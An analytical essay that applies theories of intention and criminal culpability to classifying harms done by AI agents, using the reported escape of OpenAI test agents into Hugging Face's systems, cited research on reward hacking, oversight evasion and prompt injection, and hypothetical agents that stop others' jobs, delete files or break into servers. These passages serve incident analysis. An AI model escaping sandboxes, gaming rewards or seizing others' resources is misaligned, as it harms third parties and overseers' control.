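# Intended, Foreseen or Accidental: Classifying Harm Done by AI Agents in Pursuit of a Goal

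## What is being classified, and whose intention counts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later wrote in its technical report that the agents' actions "were unintended and were a byproduct" of attempts to solve the test. Reports on AI incidents often use the word "unintended", which doesn't specify how the harm came about. An agent may do harm because the harm helps it finish its task, it may expect the harm and carry on anyway, or it may not expect any harm at all. Moral philosophers and criminal courts have long made these distinctions about human conduct. Applying them to an AI agent first requires specifying whose intention is meant, because the several people behind any agent have intentions too.

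### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer), a web browser or an email account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a scientific meeting in May of that year, includes the ability to make plans, and notes in its glossary that researchers define such terms differently. Planning is the feature that matters for classifying harm, because a program without a plan can cause damage but it makes no sense to ask what the damage was for.

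An agent's plan usually contains steps that nobody gave it. An agent told to run a calculation may install software, look for a missing file or ask for more computing power. Behaviour is instrumental when an agent chooses it because it helps reach a further goal. Most instrumental behaviour is harmless, and it is a large part of why people use agents. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) imagine a worse case, in which a coding agent is rewarded for how many of its code changes go into use. The agent writes mediocre tests that its own code will pass easily, and in time it starts to acquire resources and evade oversight because both help it get more code accepted.

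The easy tests are a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as maximising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real objective, while bypassing the objective itself. The term refers to the designers' intention, and the agent may have chosen the route precisely because it led to the score.

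Evidence about an agent's plan often comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before or between its actions. Incident reports and alignment assessments both use this evidence. An incident report describes a case in which an AI system's failure or misuse did harm or could have. An alignment assessment studies whether a model's goals and conduct match what its developer wants. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report related work on the Hugging Face agents, which they did as outsiders on OpenAI's premises.

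The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The operator is whoever sets up the agent and puts it to work. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe the operator as controlling the agent's objectives, standing instructions, tools and the software loop that keeps it running. They distinguish the operator from the vendor, which hosts the model and keeps logs of its use. Vendor and developer are often the same firm, though some vendors host open-source models that other organisations trained. The user who types a request may be the operator or the operator's customer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and operator, because it had trained the models and was also running the agents.

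### Three questions in one word

When someone calls a harm unintended, they may mean that the developer did not want it, that the operator did not want it, or that the agent's own plan did not aim at it. These can differ. For example, an operator who wants a rival's records destroyed can tell an agent that the records are old backups due for deletion. The operator then intends the loss, while the agent believes it is only deleting old backups. More often, an agent pursues something that neither its developer nor its operator wanted.

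Press coverage of the Hugging Face breach mixed these meanings. Headlines called the agent "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward in reply: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." OpenAI's and Woodward's statements are compatible, because the company was describing what it had wanted and Woodward was describing the goal the agent was working towards, which OpenAI had set.

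*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses "intention" in a restricted sense, to mean the "state of the world" that an agent plans towards. An agent can have an intention in this sense without having feelings, malice or a conscience. This sense is enough for asking what part a harm played in the agent's plan. Whether the agent can deserve blame is a separate question.

Three versions of a hypothetical case help separate the questions. In each, an operator tells an agent to finish a large computing job by midnight on machines that several teams share. The agent finishes on time but harms another team in doing so.

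- **The stopped job.** The agent works out that it has too few machines to meet the deadline. It stops the other team's job and takes over the machines.
- **The delayed job.** The agent can meet the deadline if it runs at full load. It notes in its chain of thought that the other team's job will finish late, and goes ahead.
- **The deleted files.** The agent is short of disk space and deletes a folder that it takes for leftovers from its own earlier attempts. The folder belongs to the other team.

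In the stopped job, the harm is a means, an event the agent brings about because its plan depends on it. The machines come free only if the other job stops. The delay is a foreseen side effect, because the agent expects it but the plan would work equally well if the other team had nothing to run that night. The lost files are an accident, because the agent neither aimed at the loss nor expected it.

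The agent stops a job, loads the machines and deletes a folder, all to meet the deadline. Because all of these actions are instrumental, calling an action instrumental does not show whether the *harm* was a means. Deleting the folder served the plan by freeing disk space, and the other team's loss contributed nothing to it.

Neither the developer nor the operator wanted any of this, so both could truthfully say in every version that the harm was unintended. Someone who knew only what they said could not tell the stopped job from the deleted files.

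### How published definitions sort the same harm

Chocron and colleagues classify harm by the operator's wishes alone, which suits their purpose of tracing harmful agents to the accounts that run them. A person whom an agent harasses, or a company whose servers it floods, can see the damage without knowing whose agent is responsible. They propose planting a distinctive piece of text, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it, and having the vendor search its logs for that text. A benign operator lets the text reach the model unchanged, but a malicious one may add a filter that rewrites whatever the agent reads, in which case the search needs canaries that survive rewriting. Since the operator's intention determines which method will work, they define unintentional harm as harmful behaviour by an agent whose operator does not seek the harmful outcome.

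By that definition, harm that an agent pursues deliberately can still be unintentional. In one of their examples, a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates into harassment. The agent reduces cancellations by pressuring customers, so the pressure is a means in its plan. In another example, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The slowdown doesn't help the monitoring, so it is a foreseen side effect if the agent expected it and an accident if not, and it is unclear from the example which applies. They also include a browsing agent that meets a hidden instruction on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. In that case, an outsider who is neither the developer nor the operator intended the harm.

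Chocron and colleagues recognize that agents can adopt intermediate goals that are "locally coherent from the agent's perspective" and that no operator foresaw. They also classify harm from these goals, along with the Hugging Face breach, as unintentional. That works for finding the right account, but it would mislead a reader who took "unintentional" to describe what the agent was doing.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to reversing the everyday meaning of "unintended". The paper studies agents that operate an ordinary desktop computer, and it defines unintended behaviour as unsafe behaviour that departs from the user's intentions although the user's instructions were harmless. It also requires the behaviour to show "coordinated, goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome". An accidental slip, such as clicking Delete instead of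 Save, is therefore not unintended behaviour in this sense, because the agent was not trying to do what it did.

In the leading example from Jones and colleagues, a user wants a new account with restricted remote access to a computer. The agent changes the login settings for the whole system, and everyone can now log in by a weaker method. Jones and colleagues write that the agent did this "inadvertently", and elsewhere that it took "deliberate action". Both descriptions can be true, since the agent changed the setting on purpose because it misread the task as requiring the change. That leaves open whether it also expected the system to become less secure, which would make the harm a foreseen side effect rather than an accident.

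They also found such behaviour easy to provoke. Starting from ordinary computer tasks, they had a program make small, innocent-looking changes to the instructions, watch what the agent did and revise the wording. For operating-system tasks, up to 72.5% of the starting variants led Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause harm. Because the program was searching for failures, this figure measures how easily a search finds them and is weak evidence of how often they happen in normal use.

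Shah and colleagues take the agent's own state of mind into account. They call it misuse when a user deliberately directs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, misalignment when the system itself *knowingly* causes harm against that intent, and a mistake when the system did not know its outputs would lead to harm. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, and causes an outage.

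This scheme separates the deleted files from the other two versions of the midnight job, but not those two from each other, since an agent acts knowingly both when it stops a job and when it foresees a delay. Shah and colleagues also use "know" very broadly, to cover any factor in the model or its training that could in principle predict the harm, even one the model could not put into words. A loan-screening system with a learned bias against minority applicants would count as knowing. Few people would say that such a system foresaw anything, so a label of misalignment in their sense does not show that the agent expected the harm.

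Elsewhere, the standard is usually some human's purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a malfunction as a failure to operate "as intended by its developer or user", and under its entry on alignment the relevant intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, codes whether the harm arose from the use the provider intended, and counts harm from the system's own errors as arising from that use. One definition of scheming, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), refers to both the agent's intention and the company's: "Intentionally and covertly pursuing an objective misaligned with RobotCorp's intentions."

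The table applies three of these schemes to the midnight job. None of the works discusses the case, so the entries are inferences from their definitions. The bottom row is constructed from older terms in ethics and law.

| Scheme | Stopped job | Delayed job | Deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocron and colleagues (operator's aims) | unintentional harm | unintentional harm | unintentional harm |
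| Jones and colleagues (user's intentions, plus goal-directed action) | unintended behaviour | unclear: the action has a goal, but the delay is no part of it | probably a general mistake, so outside the definition |
| Shah and colleagues (developer's intent, plus the system's knowledge) | misalignment | misalignment | mistake |
| Part the harm plays in the agent's plan | means | foreseen side effect | accident |

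### What depends on the label

One reason for the finer sorting is that the label may change how people ought to judge the conduct morally. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing harm as a foreseen side effect may sometimes be permissible when causing the same harm as a means would not be. If that is right, and if it carries over to AI agents, stopping the other team's job is harder to justify than delaying it, even when the team loses the same number of hours. If the doctrine is wrong, the judgment should depend on the hours lost, what the agent knew and what else it could have done.

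Either way, the people behind the agent have to be judged separately from its plan. An operator who gave the agent the power to stop other people's jobs, or to delete files without checking whose they were, may have been careless whatever the agent planned. Chocron and colleagues similarly say that their own scheme leaves open whether an operator who did not seek the harm is responsible for it.

The other, practical reason is that the label may help people predict what the agent will do next and decide what to repair. Suppose the operator of the midnight job removes the command for stopping other teams' work. An agent that needed those machines still needs them, and it may look for another way to get them. An agent that delayed another team only by running at full load finishes just as well if that team moves its work elsewhere, because its plan never required anyone to be late. Putting the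 owner's name on the folder might have been enough to save the deleted files.

Some researchers already classify cases on the assumption that different kinds need different fixes. Shah and colleagues recommend handling mistakes with ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, automatic checks on an agent's actions and gradual deployment. They recommend handling misalignment with better training and, if that fails, treating the AI system as an untrusted insider by monitoring it and limiting its access. Jones and colleagues leave general mistakes out of their definition because they expect more capable models to stop making them, but they do not expect capability alone to eliminate the goal-directed kind. Both proposals distinguish accidents from other cases, but neither gives a reason to fix the stopped job and the delayed job differently. Whether such a reason exists depends on how differently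 agents that use harm as a means later behave from agents that only foresee it, if they differ at all.

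## How to tell a means from a side effect

To compare agents that use harm with agents that merely expect it, we first have to tell them apart. This is easier in the midnight job, where each version states the agent's plan, than after a real incident, when an investigator has a log of commands, some reasoning text and a team whose work did not get done. Philosophers of action have met the same difficulty with people. Their tests are worth trying on the stopped job and the delayed job before anyone relies on them for harder cases.

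### Reasons and descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (second edition, 1963) that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, uses everyday examples to separate this sense from others. "A fuse blew" explains why the lights went out by giving a cause, while "He needed more coffee" explains why a man suddenly left a lecture by giving his reason. The question does not apply when a person did not know they were doing the thing, or when the movement was involuntary.

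Anscombe's best-known example is a man working a pump. He moves his arm up and down to pump water, he pumps water to fill the tank that supplies a house, and he fills the tank to poison the people inside. As the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* explains, an answer to "Why?" is often a further description of the same action, so asking it repeatedly puts the descriptions in order. The pump may also click as he works. He hears the clicking, but it is not in the series because he does nothing in order to make the pump click.

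In the stopped job, the agent ended the other team's work to free machines it wanted for meeting the deadline, so ending the work was a means to its goal. In the delayed job, the agent knew it was making the other team late, but the lateness was a side effect of running at full load and served no purpose for the agent.

Anscombe added a check, which is that a person can't do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the other won't happen. If the first agent learns that its command won't free any machines, it can no longer be sending the command in order to free them. The second agent could learn that the other team will finish on time after all and still carry on at full load for the same reason as before.

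An agent asked for its reasons may give the wrong answer. Speaks objects that people deceive themselves about why they act, and a model's account of its own reasons may be no more reliable. Anscombe wrote that an inquiry should first consider "what a man actually does" rather than start inside his mind, though philosophers had tended to consider his actions last.

In Donald Davidson's account, summarised in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Intention* (2009), the answer to "Why?" is that the agent favours actions with some feature and believes that this action has it. An action has many features, but the agent acts because of only a few of them, so the same action can be intentional under some descriptions and unintentional under others. In Davidson's example, a person flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are three descriptions of one action,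 which is intentional only under the first two.

In the stopped job, the agent sent a command, ended a process, freed some machines and cost another team a night's work. All four describe the same action. "Freed some machines" names the feature that the agent favoured. In the delayed job, "made the other team late" names a feature that the agent knew about and did not favour. The choice of words matters in an incident report, since "the agent ran its job at full load" and "the agent delayed a colleague's work" are both accurate, and a reader of the second would probably suppose that the delay was the point. (The deleted files show a different gap. Anscombe's own example is a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank.)

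Davidson's account covers an action already under way. He later recognised that it left out intentions for the future, such as a plan to review a book one has not yet opened. An AI agent working through a long task has many such intentions, so its plans provide more evidence for a test than its current action alone.

### The two bombers

In Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), two pilots want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried a good deal about this and concluded that the military gain outweighs it. Bratman thinks that only Terror Bomber intends their deaths, though both pilots know the children will die.

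Bratman's reason is that an intention shapes later planning in three ways that an expectation does not.

An agent that intends a harm has to work out how to cause it. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full and what kind of bomb will kill the children, while Strategic Bomber only has to solve problems about the plant. Likewise, the agent in the stopped job has to identify the other team's process, find a command that will end it and check that it has permission to use that command. The agent in the delayed job has no reason to look up anything about the other team.

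An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Suppose each pilot is considering a troop movement that would help the war effort but alarm the enemy into evacuating the school. Strategic Bomber can order the movement, but Terror Bomber has to reject it because it would defeat his plan. In the computing case, suppose a routine clean-up would speed up the agent's work slightly but restart any job that had stopped that evening. The agent that stopped the other team's job has to skip the clean-up. If the same clean-up would help the other team finish on time, the agent in the case where the job is only delayed can run it without giving up anything.

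The last mark is that the agent checks whether it is achieving what it intends and adjusts its behaviour if it isn't. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber changes his target, but Strategic Bomber still flies to the plant. In the stopped-job case, the agent checks that the machines are free and stops the other job again if it restarts by itself. In the delayed-job case, the agent doesn't check whether anyone is late. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) turned these three marks into a formal logic meant partly for specifying artificial agents.

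The marks concern what an agent would do, which a particular log may not show. If the first stop command works, the agent has no need to send another, so an investigator will find no second attempt even if the agent would have made one. A log without repeated attempts is therefore only weak evidence that a harm was a side effect. Repeated attempts are stronger evidence that it was a means, because if an agent restores a harm each time it lapses, it is hard to say that the agent merely expected it.

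Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the story leaves out what the pilots believe. If both think that killing the children would weaken the enemy and that destroying the plant would too, the story doesn't explain why Terror Bomber chose the children. If their beliefs differ, the story doesn't rule out that Strategic Bomber would have bombed the school had he thought it would work. Di Nucci is criticizing the moral use of the example, but the point also applies to classification. The label "foreseen side effect" describes the plan the agent adopted given what it believed, not what it would have done in other circumstances. The agent in the delayed job had enough machines, but it might have stopped the other team's job if it had been short of them.

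The other complication is that an agent's reasoning text can mention a harm the agent did not intend. The agent in the delayed job noted that the other team would finish late and went ahead, but this is not necessarily proof that it intended the lateness. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, explains why with the example of a father who cannot both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. If the father chooses the interview but treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts, he has not settled what to do, because a rational decision has to take into account the costs that made it hard. His intention can leave those costs out, because it is about the steps that remain. A note saying that the other team will be late but the deadline matters more therefore shows that the agent accepted a cost. To show that the agent intended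 the lateness, the note would have to say how the lateness was useful.

Rozeboom also thinks that Bratman has not fully explained how a person can weigh a bad effect when deciding without then intending it. Bratman appeals to personal policies, such as a policy against killing children, that stop a person from intending certain effects. But people without such a policy also foresee side effects that they don't intend. Rozeboom proposes instead that someone weighing an option has already given it an end, in the form "do this for the sake of that, if I decide to". When they decide, they intend the action for that end, and the side effects are not part of the intention.

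### "Intentionally" and "intended"

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) uses a video game example to argue against the Simple View, which holds that doing something intentionally requires intending to do exactly that.

A player in a difficult game steers a missile towards a target. He doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled and hits the target in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. Now he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. Hitting either target wins a reward, but the games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets. He knows this, but he tries for both because this gives him a better chance of hitting one. He hits target 1 through skill and in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally too.

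On the Simple View, the player must have intended to hit target 1. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so he must have intended to hit that too. But a person's intentions have to fit together into a plan that could succeed if the person's beliefs are true, or they are no use for coordination. Someone who intends to hit each target while knowing that he can't hit both is irrational. Since the player's strategy is sensible, Bratman concludes that he had neither intention, and that he hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it.

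A defender of the Simple View could answer that the player intended to hit *one of the two targets*, and that this is exactly what he did intentionally. Bratman replies that this would be right if the player had fired a single shot at the pair, or at a target whose number he could not see. In the linked games, the player watches each target separately, corrects each missile by what he sees, and stops trying for target 1 when he sees that he has hit it. *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* (1996) concludes that Bratman's argument fails, although there may be other reasons to reject the Simple View.

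Something similar can happen with an AI agent. Suppose the agent in the midnight job needs machines from either of two other teams. It sends a command to stop each team's job, knowing that the system will carry out only one of the commands. The system stops one team's job. The agent's plan won't contain a decision to stop that job in particular, so an investigator might classify the harm as a side effect. That would be a mistake, because the agent needed one of the jobs to stop and was trying to stop this one.

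On some accounts, a person can also do something intentionally without intending to. Bratman says that Strategic Bomber does not intend to kill the children, but he does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills them *intentionally*. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Intention* describes a man who takes money to pump water into a tank and carries on after he realises that the water is poisonous. It counts him as poisoning the household intentionally without intending to. Anscombe disagreed, judging that a man who knew about the poison and only wanted his pay did not poison the household intentionally. Bratman explains the difference between the two words by saying that people use "intentionally" partly to assign responsibility. He thinks this is harmless as long as it doesn't change anyone's account of what the person was planning. An incident report that says an agent "intentionally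 delayed" another team's job could mean either that the agent wanted the delay or that it knew about the delay and should answer for it. The terms "means" and "foreseen side effect" avoid this ambiguity.

### The closeness problem

So far the tests have needed only a clear description of the harm. Philippa Foot's story of trapped cave explorers, which Fischer, Ravizza and Copp quote at length in *Quinn on Double Effect* (1993), shows how much depends on that description. The explorers let a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while flood water rises behind them. They can either blast him out with a stick of dynamite or drown. Foot imagines them arguing that they would foresee his death but not intend it, because they want only to blast him out of the opening, or to blow him into small pieces.

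Foot found this ridiculous and expected that people who believe in the doctrine of double effect would too, but she pointed out that they would have trouble saying why. If they count anything "very close" to a person's literal aim as part of that aim, they have to say how close it must be.

Jonathan Bennett raised the same problem for the Terror Bomber example. The bomber wants the enemy to lose heart, and for that the civilians only have to *seem* dead until the war ends. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. Strictly, then, he intends only that they seem dead. This makes their actual deaths a foreseen side effect, in the example that was supposed to show most clearly what a means looks like.

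Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looks like an intended bad effect turns out, on closer examination, to be an intended neutral effect with a foreseen bad effect closely connected to it. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, reports that Bennett and others concluded that people can apply the distinction between intended and foreseen effects however they like.

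Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's server because a file there contains the answer to its task. The agent wants the data and has no use for the loss of confidentiality. It would have been just as satisfied if the company had published the file that morning. By Bennett's reasoning, the breach is a side effect of getting the data. The stopped job is also a side effect, since the agent wanted free machines and would not have minded if the other team's work had somehow continued without them. If such descriptions are enough to classify a harm, hardly any agent will ever use harm as a means, because we can nearly always say that it wanted some neutral event instead.

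### Proposed solutions and what they cost

Alexander Pruss's *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives a fairly direct answer to the problem of Bennett's bomber. The bomber's chosen way of making the civilians seem dead is to kill them. Even if he could have faked their deaths, killing them is part of his actual plan. The same reply applies to the agent that would have accepted a published file. The file was not public, and the agent's actual plan was to take it from a private server.

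Pruss himself says that this reply does not answer more sophisticated cases. It also creates a problem for self-defence, as Jeff McMahan shows in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994). Some philosophers hold that a person who kills an attacker in self-defence may intend only to incapacitate him, with his death as a side effect. McMahan finds this quite plausible. But if Terror Bomber intends the deaths because killing is how he makes people seem dead, then a defender who stops an attacker by killing him may intend that death too. Anyone who condemns the bomber on this ground needs another way to excuse the defender.

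On a broader answer, a harm counts as intended when it *constitutes* the means, so that what the agent set out to do is itself the harm rather than a cause of it. Blowing a man to pieces kills him without any further process. Reading confidential records without permission is likewise a breach of confidentiality as soon as it happens. In the strategic bombing, however, the explosion destroys the plant, and the children die through a further sequence of events in which the blast travels to the school.

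The constitutive account matches what most people would say about the potholers, and it partly explains what "close" means. It has three problems. One is that it is vague, since someone still has to decide when one event constitutes another and when it only causes it very quickly. David Lewis's bomber, whom Fischer and colleagues also discuss, shows how small that difference can be. He wants enemy leaders to see his bombs explode over a city from far away and conclude that the city is gone. The explosion comes an instant before it kills anyone, so the constitutive account treats the deaths as a later effect that he doesn't intend, although his conduct seems as bad as Terror Bomber's.

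The account also classifies many acceptable acts as intended harm. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life, for example, intends the loss of the leg. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Doctrine of Double Effect* accepts that result, because believers in the doctrine don't hold that every intended harm is wrong. Killing in self-defence and throwing oneself on a grenade are harder cases for the account, because many believers would like to classify those deaths as side effects.

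The third drawback matters most for AI agents. Whether reading a file constitutes a breach depends on who has permission to read it, and an agent can be wrong about that. An agent that mistakenly believes it has permission commits a breach without intending one, just as Oedipus did not intend to strike his father. An investigator who knows that one event constitutes another therefore can't conclude anything about intention without also knowing what the agent believed.

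Warren Quinn tried to avoid the question of closeness. In 1989 he proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves its purpose, and whether that involvement at least partly causes them harm. If both are true, it is harmful direct agency. If the agent intends no such involvement, or the involvement it intends doesn't contribute to the harm, its agency is indirect. The harm doesn't have to be useful, and nobody has to decide whether the agent intended it. Terror Bomber's agency is direct because he needs the civilians to be under his bombs, whether he needs them to be dead or only to seem dead. The same goes for Lewis's bomber. In the midnight job, the agent that stops the other team's work involves the team directly, while the agent that runs at full load has no plans for the team. The intruder uses the company's private records to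 finish its task, so its agency is direct even if it cared only about the data.

Fischer and colleagues collected cases that count against Quinn's test. In one, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he gets Sam to leave by making up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing along the road there and foresees that one of them will kill Sam. Jack only needs Sam to leave and gains nothing from his death, so the death looks like a foreseen side effect. But under Quinn's test it counts as direct agency, because Jack involved Sam in something for his own purposes and Sam died as a result.

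The test also makes the opposite mistake, classing agency as indirect when it should count as direct. Suppose a terror bomber aims at a school, misses and hits a hospital. What he planned for the children in the school never happened, so it harmed no one, and the test classes his agency as indirect. In another case, some people send Mary, who knows nothing of the danger, into a library where a bomb is about to go off beside valuable books. In one version, they tell her to carry away the box that contains the bomb, and she dies doing so. In the other, they give her a steel case and tell her to put the books inside, but she forgets her instructions, carries the bomb away and dies. Quinn has to call the second version indirect because she didn't do what they planned, so he also has to say that it is easier to justify. Fischer and colleagues object that her mistake can hardly improve what the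 people who sent her did.

These objections also apply to software. Suppose the agent in the midnight job tries to stop one team's work but mistypes the job number and stops another team's instead. Quinn's test would class the harm as indirect, because the agent's plan for the first team harmed nobody and it had no plan for the second. An incident report that recorded only "indirect" would omit that the agent was trying to take somebody's machines. Quinn's test combines what the agent planned with what happened, and a report should record them separately.

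In 2000, Frances Kamm proposed a distinction between acting *in order to* bring about an effect and acting *because* it will occur. In her example, a host wants to give a party for fun but won't do so if she has to clean up alone. She expects her guests to feel indebted to her and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, since otherwise she would cancel it. But she doesn't give it in order to make them feel indebted, and if they seemed unlikely to feel that way, she wouldn't try to change that.

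An agent can be in the same position. Suppose that running at full load will produce more output than the shared disk can hold, unless the other team's job falls behind and leaves space free. The agent predicts that the other job will fall behind, and goes ahead because of that. If it expected the other job to keep up, it would choose a slower method rather than interfere. It relies on the delay, but it doesn't run at full load in order to cause it. A simple counterfactual test would wrongly classify the delay as a means, because the agent would have acted differently if it hadn't expected one. Bratman's third mark gives a better answer, because the agent would not do anything to keep the other team late.

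Kamm's distinction adds a category between means and side effect. An investigator will rarely have the evidence to use it, because most logs don't show what an agent would have done if a convenient harm had not occurred. A critic may also doubt that the extra category is innocent, since an agent that won't proceed without the harm is in some sense using it. Lawrence Masek draws a similar distinction, according to an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry on double effect. He defines what an agent intends as narrowly as possible, then separates side effects that help to motivate the agent from those that don't. The narrow definition is at least consistent, but it implies that the explorers don't intend the fat man's death, so anyone who adopts it needs some other reason to condemn the explosion.

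There is no generally agreed way to tell a means from a side effect. The encyclopedia's current entry on double effect says that "no clear resolution of this problem has emerged". This is a serious problem for a moral doctrine that allows some harms and forbids others depending on whether they are means or side effects, but it matters less for someone classifying incidents, who can record disputed cases as a separate group.

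### A rule for classifying harm

The first step of the following rule comes from Anscombe and Davidson, and the second comes from Bratman. None of these philosophers proposes the third step, a separate entry for constitutive harm.

1. **Describe the event.** Say what the agent did and what happened, in words that don't assume an answer. "The agent read 4,000 customer records on a server it had no permission to use" is better than "the agent attacked the company" or "the agent retrieved the data it needed". List separate events separately, including any that the agent attempted and failed to bring about.
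2. **Ask what part each event played in the plan.** An event is a means if the agent had to work out how to bring it about, had to avoid other steps that would have prevented it, and would have tried again if it had failed. If the agent expected the event and would have let it lapse, the event is a foreseen side effect. Use the plan that the agent actually followed, even if a harmless plan would have served it equally well.
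3. **Record constitutive harm separately.** Ask whether anything further had to happen, once a step in the plan was complete, for someone to suffer the harm. If not, the harm constitutes the means. Enter it under that name, and note whether the agent knew the facts that made the step harmful.

Giving constitutive harm its own entry lets people who disagree about closeness use the same report without going back to the logs. Readers who think this harm is intended can count it as a means, and those who prefer the narrow definition can count it as a side effect.

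The table shows how the rule applies to the two jobs and to the agent that broke into a server, assuming that agent knew it had no permission and expected the company to take its service offline for repairs.

| Case | Means | Constitutive harm | Foreseen side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped job | ending the other team's process and taking its machines | the team loses machines it was using, as the agent knew | the team's results arrive late |
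| Delayed job | running at full load | none | the other team finishes late |
| Server break-in | reading the private file | breach of confidentiality, as the agent knew | customers lose the service during repairs |

The agent stopped the other team's job as a means of getting the machines for the evening. The late results the next morning were only a side effect, because the delay was of no use to the agent. A report that gave the whole incident one label would leave out either the means or the side effect.

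## Accident, mistake, recklessness and wilful blindness

That table omits the deleted files because the other team's loss was an accident. But agents can cause accidents in quite different ways, some of which are hard to excuse.

### Kinds of accident

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin imagined two neighbours whose donkeys graze in the same field. One of them decides to shoot his own donkey. In the first version of the story, he kills the donkey he aimed at, then finds that it was his neighbour's. In the second, he aims at his own donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits his neighbour's. Austin held that the man shot his neighbour's donkey by mistake in the first version, because he was wrong about whose it was, and by accident in the second, because he hit an animal he wasn't aiming at. People also use "accident" more loosely, to cover both.

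In the original story of the deleted files, the agent makes a *mistake of fact*. It deletes the folder it meant to delete, but wrongly believes that the folder holds leftovers from its own earlier attempts. Suppose instead that it identifies its own folder correctly, but a stray space in the command makes the system delete the neighbouring folder too. This is a *slip in execution*, like the shot that hit the wrong donkey. If the agent empties a whole temporary directory without considering whether anyone else uses it, it acts from *ignorance*, because it has no belief about the owner.

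These failures need different fixes. Labelling the folder with its owner's name may correct a false belief, but it won't stop a stray space from deleting the wrong files. A confirmation prompt that lists the affected files might prevent that error. Ignorance and mistake can be hard to tell apart in a log. If the agent wrote "removing my old output", it believed the folder was its own. If it wrote nothing, it may have assumed the same or never thought about whose folder it was.

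In a *deviant causal chain*, an agent gets the result it wanted, but by a route so unlike its plan that it hardly seems to have brought the result about intentionally. Donald Davidson discussed a man who shoots at someone and misses, but whose shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. In a similar version of the folder example, the agent knows that the folder belongs to the other team and tries to delete it anyway. The system refuses, but the refused command sets off a security script that wipes the shared disk, including the folder. Only the route was accidental, since the agent was trying to destroy the files. If an incident report calls the loss an accident and doesn't list the failed attempt as its own event, readers won't learn that the agent made one.

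### The four states of the Model Penal Code

Whether an agent should have taken more care is a separate question from how an accident happened. Criminal law has graded terms for answering it, and the best-known set is in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, adopted in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code is a template, not a law in force, and Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that it urges legislatures to replace vague words such as "maliciously" with four defined states of mind. Many did, including the New Hampshire General Court in its *General Requirements of Culpability*. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code's culpability provisions are its most significant influence on American criminal law.

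The table gives the Code's test for a harmful result. The examples in the right-hand column are invented. In each one, the agent deletes the same folder and the other team loses the same files.

| State of mind | Test | The agent's state of mind when it deletes the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | It wants the other team's job to crash for lack of the files and release its machines |
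| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | It only wants disk space, but knows whose files they are and that no copy exists |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | It thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the folder is someone else's |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | It never considers the risk, although the listing it has just printed shows another owner |

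If a fault in the system had shown the agent as the folder's owner, the agent would probably have been blameless.

The second row raises the closeness problem again, because one could argue that the agent intended only to free the space, not to destroy the files. Under the Code, this argument makes no difference to any offence for which knowledge is enough. The agent knew the other team would lose the files, so nobody has to decide whether that loss was part of its aim.

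Recklessness needs its own label because it does not fit well into the three categories of means, foreseen side effect and accident. The reckless agent thinks the folder is probably its own, so it doesn't expect the loss, and by elimination the loss would count as an accident. But few people would accept that description from an agent that had put the risk at one in three.

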